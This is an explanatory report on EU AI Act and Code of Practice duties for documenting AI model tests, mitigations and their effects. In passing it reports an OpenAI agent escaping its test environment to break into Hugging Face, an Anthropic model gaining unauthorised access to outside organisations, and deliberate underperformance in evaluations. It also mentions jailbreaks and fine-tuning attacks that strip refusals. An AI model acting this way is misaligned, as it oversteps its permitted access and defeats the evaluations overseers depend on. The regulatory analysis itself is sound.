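# What providers of general-purpose AI models must document about test results, mitigations and their effects

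## What is documented, and who reads it

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. In the EU AI Act, the company that develops such a model and places it on the market is its "provider"; US state laws use the word "developer". Before a release, providers test the model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, such as helping a user break into a computer network. They add measures, called mitigations, to limit that behaviour, and they document some of this work. The best-known of these documents is the system card (or model card), which a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and mitigations.

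Governments have begun to make some of this documentation compulsory. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under *Recital 114*, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, these providers should evaluate their models, in particular before first placing them on the market, and should conduct and document adversarial testing. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave or its mitigations fail. Providers may do this in-house or use independent testers. The recital does not specify which facts they must document, in how much detail, or for which reader.

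### Tests, mitigations and model versions

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Others measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help than with an internet search alone.

A test score depends on the model and on elicitation, the tester's work to get the model to show its full ability. Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools such as web search, let it try several times and keep the best answer, or train it further on similar tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, cites earlier research in which single techniques of this kind raised a model's benchmark scores to the level of significantly larger models.

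A mitigation is a measure meant to reduce risk from a model. Providers can apply mitigations at several points, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early account of most of them. OpenAI removed some unwanted material from the data before training, then trained the model to refuse certain requests. In part of this training, GPT-4 itself graded each answer against a written rubric, classifying it as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. It also set usage policies, limited access to the finished model and monitored for abuse. Many providers now also run filters, often separate classifier models, that check what users send and what the model returns. Some try "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge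 from a model after training.

Because several of these layers sit outside the model, a provider can release one model with different sets of mitigations, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers) to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some mitigations lifted, and Anthropic offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept this arrangement in November. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

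Other versions exist only for testing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety mitigations, which refuses nothing. A provider that trains for helpfulness and refusal at the same time has no such version left over from development, so it has to build a "helpful-only" version separately. Results from a version without safety mitigations are called pre-mitigation results, and those from the version users receive, with its mitigations active, are called post-mitigation results. A provider may also have run some of its tests on snapshots from earlier in training, which are often less capable than the model that reaches the market.

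### What one test can document

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks from a cyberattack on a practice network, such as finding a flaw in a server and writing code to exploit it. The model completes 60 with mitigations off and 5 with them on.

Both counts are test results. A note that the provider used refusal training and a filter on cyber requests describes the mitigations applied. The drop from 60 to 5 is the mitigation effect, which is the measured difference in behaviour with and without a mitigation under stated test conditions. The size of the effect depends on those conditions. If the evaluator typed every request plainly, the count of 5 is poor evidence about an attacker who spends a week disguising them. Against that attacker, the count might rise to 40, which would shrink the effect from 55 tasks to 20 even though the model and its mitigations were the same.

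A provider or evaluator can document test results, mitigations or the mitigations' effects without documenting the others. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models' cyber mitigations were disabled for the tests, and the Institute warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with mitigations on, as they are in public use. These pre-mitigation results are not evidence of how well OpenAI's mitigations work, and the Institute did not present them as such.

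Figures about mitigations need the same care. Anthropic disclosed in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's mitigations trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes flag harmless requests. This is useful to a customer, but it measures how often the mitigations trigger, not how many attacks they stop. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. This compares two different models, so the 82% combines the effect of the mitigations with that of every other change between the models. Isolating the mitigations' effect requires running the same test on the same model with and without them, as Bowen and colleagues want providers to do.

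If a reader sees only the 5 out of 100, there are three possible explanations. The model may be unable to do the tasks, it may be able to do them but have refused, or the tester may have elicited it poorly, with weak prompts or missing tools. McCaslin and colleagues note that published reports do not always let a reader tell these apart. The difference matters for safety, because an attacker who steals the model or talks it out of refusing gains little if it is unable to do the tasks, but gets a model that can do all 60 tasks if it had refused. If the tester elicited it poorly, the reader learns very little about what the model can do.

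Real tests have gone wrong in each of these respects. Meta ran cybersecurity evaluations on models that it described as "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues found that those models still persistently refused. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on school mathematics competitions, a bug limited the length of its answers, so OpenAI fixed it and ran the exams again. An answer key that accepts only one unit of measurement can also lower a score. Unlearning makes "unable" harder to distinguish from "refused", because a model may appear ignorant in a test while a determined attacker can still retrieve the knowledge. Even a pre-mitigation score is not necessarily a model's highest. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher after mitigation on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because training the pre-mitigation version never to refuse had reduced its ability.

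High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. A model that breaks into a hardened network in every completed run can do it, however well the tester elicited its abilities. To interpret a low score, the reader needs to know which version of the model the tester used, which mitigations were active, how often the model refused and what the tester did to draw out its ability.

### Keeping, handing over and publishing

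The word "document" can cover three separate duties. A provider may have to keep a record in case anyone later asks for the facts, publish it, or give it to an authority such as the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Recital 114, a provider should document its adversarial testing, but this does not in itself oblige it to publish anything. A company that publishes a long system card may still have kept poor records of the tests behind it.

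One reason to separate the duties is that true information can help someone cause harm, a risk called an information hazard. A list of the prompts that got past a filter would be as useful to an attacker as to a regulator. Bowen and colleagues therefore want providers to disclose detailed results to approved government bodies and meet a lower minimum for public disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues would let a provider leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shows them to an independent body and includes that body's statement. The statement is an attestation if the body signs that it has seen the withheld evidence and states what that evidence supports.

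How much detail is enough depends on the reader, and there are four main ones.

The public includes journalists, academics and people affected by a model they have never used. They want to know whether the risk is acceptable and whether they can believe the provider. Most will never check a method themselves but depend on experts who can, so an unsupported assurance is of little use to them. McCaslin and colleagues cite a warning from the drug industry, where Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They also say that publishing early notice of a dangerous capability gives others time to prepare defences.

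A regulator needs the sensitive details to make decisions about release, access and compliance. It also needs results from both before and after mitigation, because post-mitigation results alone would not distinguish a harmless model from one that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them. Bowen and colleagues argue that the second kind of model may be fit for release on the provider's own servers, with restrictions, but that publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would be unsafe, because users could then remove the refusals.

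Companies that build on the model need to know which mitigations come with it, which they must add, and which legitimate requests from their own customers it will block. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that these companies need to see a model's risks in the context of the system they are building, which a card about the model alone does not show. The cards themselves are often incomplete. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) examined ten model cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models then popular on the sharing platform Hugging Face. All ten covered the quality of data, training or results. Only one explained measures to make the model more robust or less harmful, and none explained security against outside threats. The sample is small and leans towards openly shared models, so it is weak evidence about the largest providers.

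To repeat a test, or at least judge whether it was run properly, independent evaluators need the exact model version, the settings and the elicitation methods, and sometimes a version that ordinary users never get. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested post-mitigation models, possibly because providers gave them nothing else. Britain's AI Security Institute has since had more access. For the simulations in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it turned off the model's cyber classifiers, which exist to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

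### From the model card to the system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card before the chatbots it now accompanies existed. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and such errors tended to surface only after release. The paper proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, much as an electronic component comes with a datasheet. The card had nine sections, from basic details and intended use to caveats, and the main requirement was that developers break results down by group. On the sample card for a smile detector, this breakdown showed that the model too often labelled older men as smiling when they were not.

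The proposal had one line on mitigations, under "ethical considerations", where developers were to name the risk mitigation strategies they had used. The template had no separate question about whether the strategies had worked. The second sample card came close to showing this, though, by comparing two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth, after the team had applied techniques to reduce bias, performed more equally across the groups.

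In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022), Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed documenting whole systems, rather than individual models, with "system cards" that cover a system's components and how they interact. Meta published a pilot card for the ranking of posts on Instagram. Its *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that one image classifier may flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier does not describe either product. Meta also warned that too much detail could help attackers reverse-engineer a system.

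OpenAI cited both lines of work when it attached a system card to its report on GPT-4 in March 2023. The card covered policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model. OpenAI enlisted more than 50 outside experts to probe for risks. The card compared GPT-4-early, an early version with minimal mitigations, with the version OpenAI launched. Much of the comparison consisted of examples that OpenAI acknowledged cherry-picking to illustrate particular concerns.

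Other companies' cards from that period varied a lot, even between models from the same company. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, records that Meta broke down the training data for its LLaMA model by source, but described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The terms "model card", "system card" and "model report" now often refer to the same kind of document.

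Mitchell and colleagues foresaw the main weakness of model cards, writing that a card's accuracy relies on the integrity of its creator. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether intended or not. They recommended using cards alongside other tools, such as third-party audits and adversarial testing.

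## The EU AI Act: technical documentation kept for the regulator

Under the EU AI Act, providers must document their test results and give them to the regulator on request, but they do not have to publish them.

A provider's duties depend mainly on how much computation was used to train its model. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives two thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

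| Provision | Which providers | What they must supply | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) with Annex XI, section 1 | All, except some open-source providers | Technical documentation on design, training, data and energy use | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Annex XI, section 2 | Those with systemic-risk models | Evaluation strategies and results, adversarial testing, model adaptations, system architecture | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
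| Article 53(1)(b) with Annex XII | All, except some open-source providers | Information needed to build the model into a product | Companies that build on the model |
| Article 53(1)(d) | All | Summary of training content | The public |
| Article 55 | Those with systemic-risk models | Reports of serious incidents, alongside duties to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and secure it | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

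These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

The open-source exception covers providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers of open-source models with systemic risk must still meet the additional duties. The provider of an exempt model without systemic risk need not keep a file on its own tests, although anyone can download the model and test it.

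In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which did not change these duties. The European Commission's list of its proposed changes included none to what model providers must document. The package postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. It also banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page.

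### The file that every provider keeps

Article 53(1)(a), as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, requires providers to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation" and contain at least the information listed in Annex XI.

That list is less clear about testing than the article. Section 1 of *Annex XI*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, applies to all providers "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". It first requires a general description of the model, including its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters and licence. The provider must then explain its main design choices, the data it used, the computing resources used for training and the energy consumed. The data include those used for testing,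 so a provider must describe where its test questions came from. Section 1 does not list test scores, so for a model without systemic risk, the duty to document results rests on the wording of Article 53 alone.

Providers can use the Model Documentation Form for this file. The form is part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, who chaired the working group for the Code's Transparency chapter, present the form as a way to compile the required information in one place. Boxes beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model.

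Most answers on the form are short, with recommended lengths of 20 words for the model's architecture, 400 for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind key design choices. The questions about testing cover the data, such as whether they are text or images and whether the provider collected them from the web, bought them or generated them. The form has no row for a test score, a test method, a refusal rate or the effect of a mitigation. Another chapter of the Code, on safety and security, covers the documentation required by section 2 of Annex XI. That chapter also requires a separate, confidential Model Report.

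A provider of a smaller model could therefore complete the form without giving any test results, even though Article 53 requires them in its documentation. In that case, the form may not satisfy the Act. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Transparency chapter is stricter about record-keeping. Signatories must have the documentation ready when they place the model on the market, update it when the model changes, and keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. They must also protect the records from unintended changes. These rules are useful for test results because a score means little if nobody can tell which version of the model produced it.

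The AI Office must request this documentation before it can see it. Under the Code, the request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may cover only the items from the form that the AI Office strictly needs at that time. National authorities send their requests through the AI Office, for example when they are checking a high-risk product that a company has built on another company's model.

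### What companies building on the model receive

Article 53(1)(b) gives companies that build on a model a right to information from its provider, and no regulator has to act first. The provider must make available enough information for them to gain "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own duties under the Act.

*Annex XII*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, sets out the minimum contents. It repeats much of the general description from Annex XI and adds practical details such as how the model interacts with other software and how much text it can take in at once. It also covers the type and origin of the data used for training and testing. It does not list test results or, apart from the acceptable use policy, mitigations.

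A company building a chemistry tutor may want to know how often the model's filters will block a student's legitimate question. Annex XII does not list that figure, but the annex is only a minimum, so the company could argue that it needs the figure to understand the model's limitations. Under the Code, signatories must answer such requests within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the information is necessary for that understanding or for compliance. The provider may protect its trade secrets, and the Act does not settle whether a filter's error rate is one. A company that believes a provider has broken the rules can complain to the AI Office.

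### Does the wording reach mitigation effects?

Article 55 imposes heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor, they must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. Section 2 of Annex XI lists what they must add to their technical documentation.

The provider must describe its evaluation strategies in detail, "including evaluation results", and give its criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. It can base the evaluations on public protocols or other methods. Where applicable, it must also describe the measures it has put in place for adversarial testing, any "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", and the system architecture, meaning how the software components feed into each other.

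Under this wording, the documentation should show that many mitigations exist. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, so it belongs among the model adaptations. A filter that checks users' requests is a software component, so it should appear in the description of the architecture. Limits on who may use the model are harder to place, although section 1 covers usage policies and methods of distribution.

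The documentation may not show whether the mitigations work. Take the model from the earlier example, which completed 60 of 100 cyberattack tasks with mitigations off and 5 with them on. Its provider could report only the result of 5, explain how it scored the tasks, describe the team that carried out adversarial testing, and mention its refusal training and its filter. Section 2, read literally, requires little more. The AI Office could not tell from this file that the model can complete 60 of the tasks with mitigations off, or that the mitigations prevent 55 of them.

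The part on adversarial testing has a similar gap. A provider must describe its measures for conducting the tests, which could mean the number of testers, their expertise and the access they had. The text does not separately require it to report how many attacks succeeded. A regulator would have to treat those findings as "evaluation results" to require them in the documentation.

There are good arguments for reading the phrase that broadly. It contains no exception for pre-mitigation results, so a provider that ran its cyber tests with and without mitigations should document both sets of results. Article 55 also requires the provider to mitigate systemic risks, and the provider would struggle to show that a mitigation reduces risk without measuring its effect.

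Even on the broad reading, section 2 covers only the comparisons a provider has chosen to make. It does not expressly require providers to run the same test with and without a mitigation, identify the version tested or count refusals. A provider that tests only the finished product has no mitigation effect to report, and its documentation can still be complete.

### What the public can see

The Act makes none of these test results public. The Code's Transparency chapter only encourages signatories to consider whether they can disclose some of their documentation. Signatories do commit to publishing contact details, so that the AI Office and companies building on the model know where to send requests.

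Article 78 requires authorities that receive the documentation to respect its confidentiality, particularly that of trade secrets and intellectual property, and to protect it against cyberattack. If the AI Office found from a provider's file that a mitigation was weak, it could act against the provider but could not simply publish the file.

The Act treats training data differently, as Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider to publish a summary of the content used to train its model, following an official template. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the summary describes public and private datasets, lists all the large publicly available ones and gives details about the removal of illegal content. It is meant mainly for copyright owners, who need to know what kinds of material a provider used before they can defend their rights. The Act thus gives outsiders facts they may need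 to protect their interests, but only about training content. A hospital worried about cyberattacks, for example, has no equivalent right to learn how well a model can break into networks or whether its mitigations prevent this.

### Powers to check the file

For a year, the duties applied but the AI Office had no power to enforce them and relied on cooperation. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex.

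Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had four main powers. It can request documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to correct a breach or mitigate a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines under Article 101.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, refuses access to a model, ignores a request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The last ground gives the documentation some weight as evidence. A provider that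 answered a question about its cyber tests with only the post-mitigation score might face a penalty if the omission misled the AI Office.

The Commission could also use Article 92 to obtain the comparison that Annex XI does not require. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies the access that the Commission can demand for an evaluation, including access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and for the ability to change the system's state during testing. The regulation does not mention versions without mitigations. But if a provider's staff work with a helpful-only version, employee-level access should include it, and evaluators who can change the system's state may be able to switch filters off.

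Other provisions protect the quality of such a test. Providers must not impose technical limits that materially impede it. The Commission can make them disable logs of its access, which would also prevent them from learning the test questions. It can appoint outside experts after considering any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on preliminary evidence of a breach.

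It is less certain how often the AI Office can use these powers. Days before enforcement began, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Even with outside help, a unit of that size is unlikely to repeat more than a fraction of the tests that providers run, so for most models the AI Office will probably have to judge the provider's own account. It has also said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are in effect structured discussions with providers.

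### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The Commission's statements are consistent with this date. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman said the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

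Virkkunen did not name the companies, but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission left out some providers it had already been in close contact with. It asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the summary of their training content.

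In Virkkunen's account, the safety questions concern what providers do rather than what they have measured. She did not mention test scores or evidence that mitigations work. The requests may cover more than she described, since Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluation. Providers must answer, and if one does not, the Commission can issue a further request and then impose a fine.

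The requests followed a summer of security incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account based on Euronews reporting, says the AI Office turned to formal requests after the two companies volunteered documents that it found insufficient. The article does not explain what was missing. In September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

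By late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question is more directly about the effects of mitigations than those Virkkunen described in August, because monitoring is a mitigation and the Commission is asking whether it still works.

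Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They object that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

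## The EU Code of Practice: a detailed report for the regulator, a summary for the public

A provider that signs the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice commits to sending the AI Office its test results without waiting for a request. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* sets out what the provider must send. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the Commission, wrote the chapter, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It applies only to models with systemic risk. Every signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

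The main document is the Model Report, which normally covers one model's tests, risks and mitigations. Signatories also keep a separate file for the technical documentation that section 2 of Annex XI requires. Under Measure 10.1, this file describes the model's architecture, evaluations and mitigations in detail. Signatories must keep it for at least ten years after the model's release and supply it on request. The public receives at most a summary of the Model Report.

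### What the Model Report contains

Measure 7.1 requires the provider to describe the model, including each version on the market and how the versions differ in mitigations and risks. Anthropic, a signatory, should therefore describe both Fable and Mythos. The provider must also supply the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's first message, and list the topics on which the model should refuse.

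Measure 7.3 requires the provider to report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For each evaluation, the provider must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model. It must also compare the scores with human baselines, where these exist, and across model versions and test settings.

In the earlier example, a provider that had run the 100 cyberattack tasks in both conditions would have to report and compare the two counts, 60 with mitigations off and 5 with them on.

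The provider must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Unlike a score, a transcript usually shows whether the model failed a task or refused it. Random selection prevents a provider from choosing only examples that suit it. Five samples usually reveal a common problem but often miss a rare one. If half of the model's answers were refusals, five random samples would include at least one about 97% of the time. If one answer in ten were faulty, five samples would miss the fault 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the provider must add any transcript that is material to understanding a risk.

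The report must describe every safety mitigation and its limitations. It must also explain how the mitigations meet the standard in Measure 5.1, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". One example of a limitation, from Samwald and colleagues, is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to identify.

### How the comparison clause changed

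Measure 7.3 also requires the provider to compare the model's risks with mitigations in place and "with the model fully elicited". The drafters arrived at this wording after two revisions.

The first draft, of November 2024, already called for a report on each model's risk assessment and mitigations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explicitly required the Model Report to compare the assessed risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". A proposed performance indicator set a target of making this comparison for 100% of the systemic risks the provider had identified.

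The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the performance indicators and kept the comparison, but added "as appropriate". The drafters explained that it may not always be appropriate to remove a mitigation, such as security measures and alignment techniques built into pre-training, the first main stage of training.

The objection is sound for some mitigations. A provider that removed dangerous biology papers from its training data would have to train a second model from scratch, with the papers included, to measure the effect of removing them. But a provider can switch off a filter on users' requests, and it can often build a helpful-only version of the model. The words "as appropriate" allowed providers to skip the comparison for these mitigations too. An exception only for mitigations that a provider cannot practically remove would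 have met the objection while still requiring the comparison for the rest.

The final text contains neither "as appropriate" nor "without", so the meaning of "fully elicited" matters a great deal. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, including because the model deliberately underperforms. Providers can use better prompts, tools, more computing time and fine-tuning. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model.

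On a strict reading, the provider must test a version with its safety mitigations off wherever it can, so the AI Office would see the score of 60 as well as the 5. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, and the appendix gives evaluation teams access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest mitigations. Under the chapter's glossary, "model" generally covers versions with limited or no mitigations. On a looser reading, a provider could leave the refusal training in place, work hard on its prompts, reach a score of 40 and call the model fully elicited.

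The strict reading fits the chapter better, because a capable attacker who obtained the weights would remove the refusals. On that reading, the final wording is also more demanding than the second draft in one respect, since a provider could have met the draft's requirement with a helpful-only model and weak prompts. But a signatory has to combine several provisions to reach the strict reading, whereas in the second draft the requirement was in one sentence.

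The AI Office could settle the matter through guidance. It already chairs a taskforce of signatories that works to apply the Code consistently. In October 2026 the European Commission also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret another part of the chapter, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing risk.

Even on the strict reading, the clause requires a provider to compare risks, which it may estimate in words. For example, it could report that mitigations lower the risk of cyberattacks from "critical" to "moderate". The scores behind those words should appear elsewhere in the report, so the AI Office could calculate the mitigations' effect itself if the provider had run the same test with and without them.

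### Testing whether mitigations work

Appendix 3.3 requires providers to evaluate how well their safety mitigations work. The more a provider relies on particular mitigations to conclude that a risk is acceptable, the broader and deeper the tests must be.

Suppose that a fully elicited model completes only 3 of the 100 cyberattack tasks, and its provider considers this harmless. The provider would release the model even without a filter, so a light check of the filter is enough. But the provider of the model that completes 60 tasks can justify release only by showing that refusal training and filters keep the number near 5, so it must test those mitigations thoroughly.

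The tests must include adversarial pressure. The appendix gives two examples: jailbreaking, in which an attacker words requests so that the model does not refuse, and fine-tuning attacks, in which the attacker trains the model to stop refusing. Providers must consider how far their mitigations work as planned, how far anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. For example, a filter that stopped every known attack in June may work poorly in September if users have shared a new one.

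These tests are model evaluations, so their methods and relevant results belong in the Model Report. The AI Office should therefore learn how many attacks succeeded, whereas under Annex XI it might not.

The appendix does not set a minimum number of attacks or hours. An afternoon of testing is clearly too little if an attacker might plausibly spend a week disguising requests, but the AI Office would have to argue this from general words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". The Code is more specific about resources. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a model's score, as happened in some of the tests described earlier.

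Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The provider must give them adequate access and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their permission. The Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings.

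### From the evidence to the release decision

A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to justify that conclusion in detail, including the safety margin. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, how the signatory made the decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

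The provider chooses the criteria itself and sets them out in another document, the Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages risk across all its models. For each of the four required risks, the Framework must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has put into the public domain a sample Framework that has a separate section on the effectiveness of mitigations.

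The safety margin must allow for weak elicitation and for attackers getting past the mitigations. A provider whose limit was 20 cyberattack tasks could not rely on a score of 5 if a persistent attacker could raise it to 40. The AI Office can check such reasoning against the provider's own limit. It can also ask why the limit is 20, because the provider must justify its criteria. But no common limit applies to all companies, so two providers with identical test results could reach different decisions and both follow their Frameworks.

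### Delivery, delays and updates

The provider must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. It may redact only what national security laws require it to withhold, so it cannot leave out a bad result to protect commercial secrets.

A signatory can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification for release and, under Measure 7.5, any information about how the model materially changes the wider risk landscape. This could include a finding that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read, which makes monitoring less reliable. The interim report can leave out the test results, the random samples and the description of mitigations, so people could be using the model for up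 to three weeks before the AI Office receives the evidence for the provider's conclusion.

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The measure's examples include new capabilities, changes in how people use the model, serious incidents or near misses, and better evaluation methods. A new jailbreak is not listed, but it would meet the general test if it defeated a mitigation that the provider had relied on to justify release. If a deliberate change to the model calls for an update, the provider must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

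The provider must also update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

### What the public receives

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

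| | Model Report for the AI Office | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Results | All relevant evaluation results | "High-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results |
| Methods | Tasks, scoring, elicitation and random samples | No express duty |
| Mitigations | All safety mitigations, with their limitations | "High-level descriptions" |
| Mitigation effects | Comparison of risks and relevant test results | No express duty |
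| Reasons for release | Detailed justification | No express duty |
| Deadline | Release, or up to 15 business days later | None |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security laws require | Details that would weaken mitigations, and sensitive commercial information |

The chapter does not define "high-level". A provider could write that it had assessed the risk of cyberattacks, found it acceptable, and put refusal training and filters in place. This describes a result and names the mitigations, but a reader could not tell whether the model can complete 60 of the 100 tasks or none, how the filters fail, or whether anyone had tried to get past them.

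There is a case for requiring more. If publication is necessary to assess a risk, the summary should contain enough information for an outsider to assess it, and that statement does not. Signatories are also meant to interpret the chapter's measures in light of their purpose. But the provider makes the initial decision on whether publication is necessary, and the chapter does not specify how to make it.

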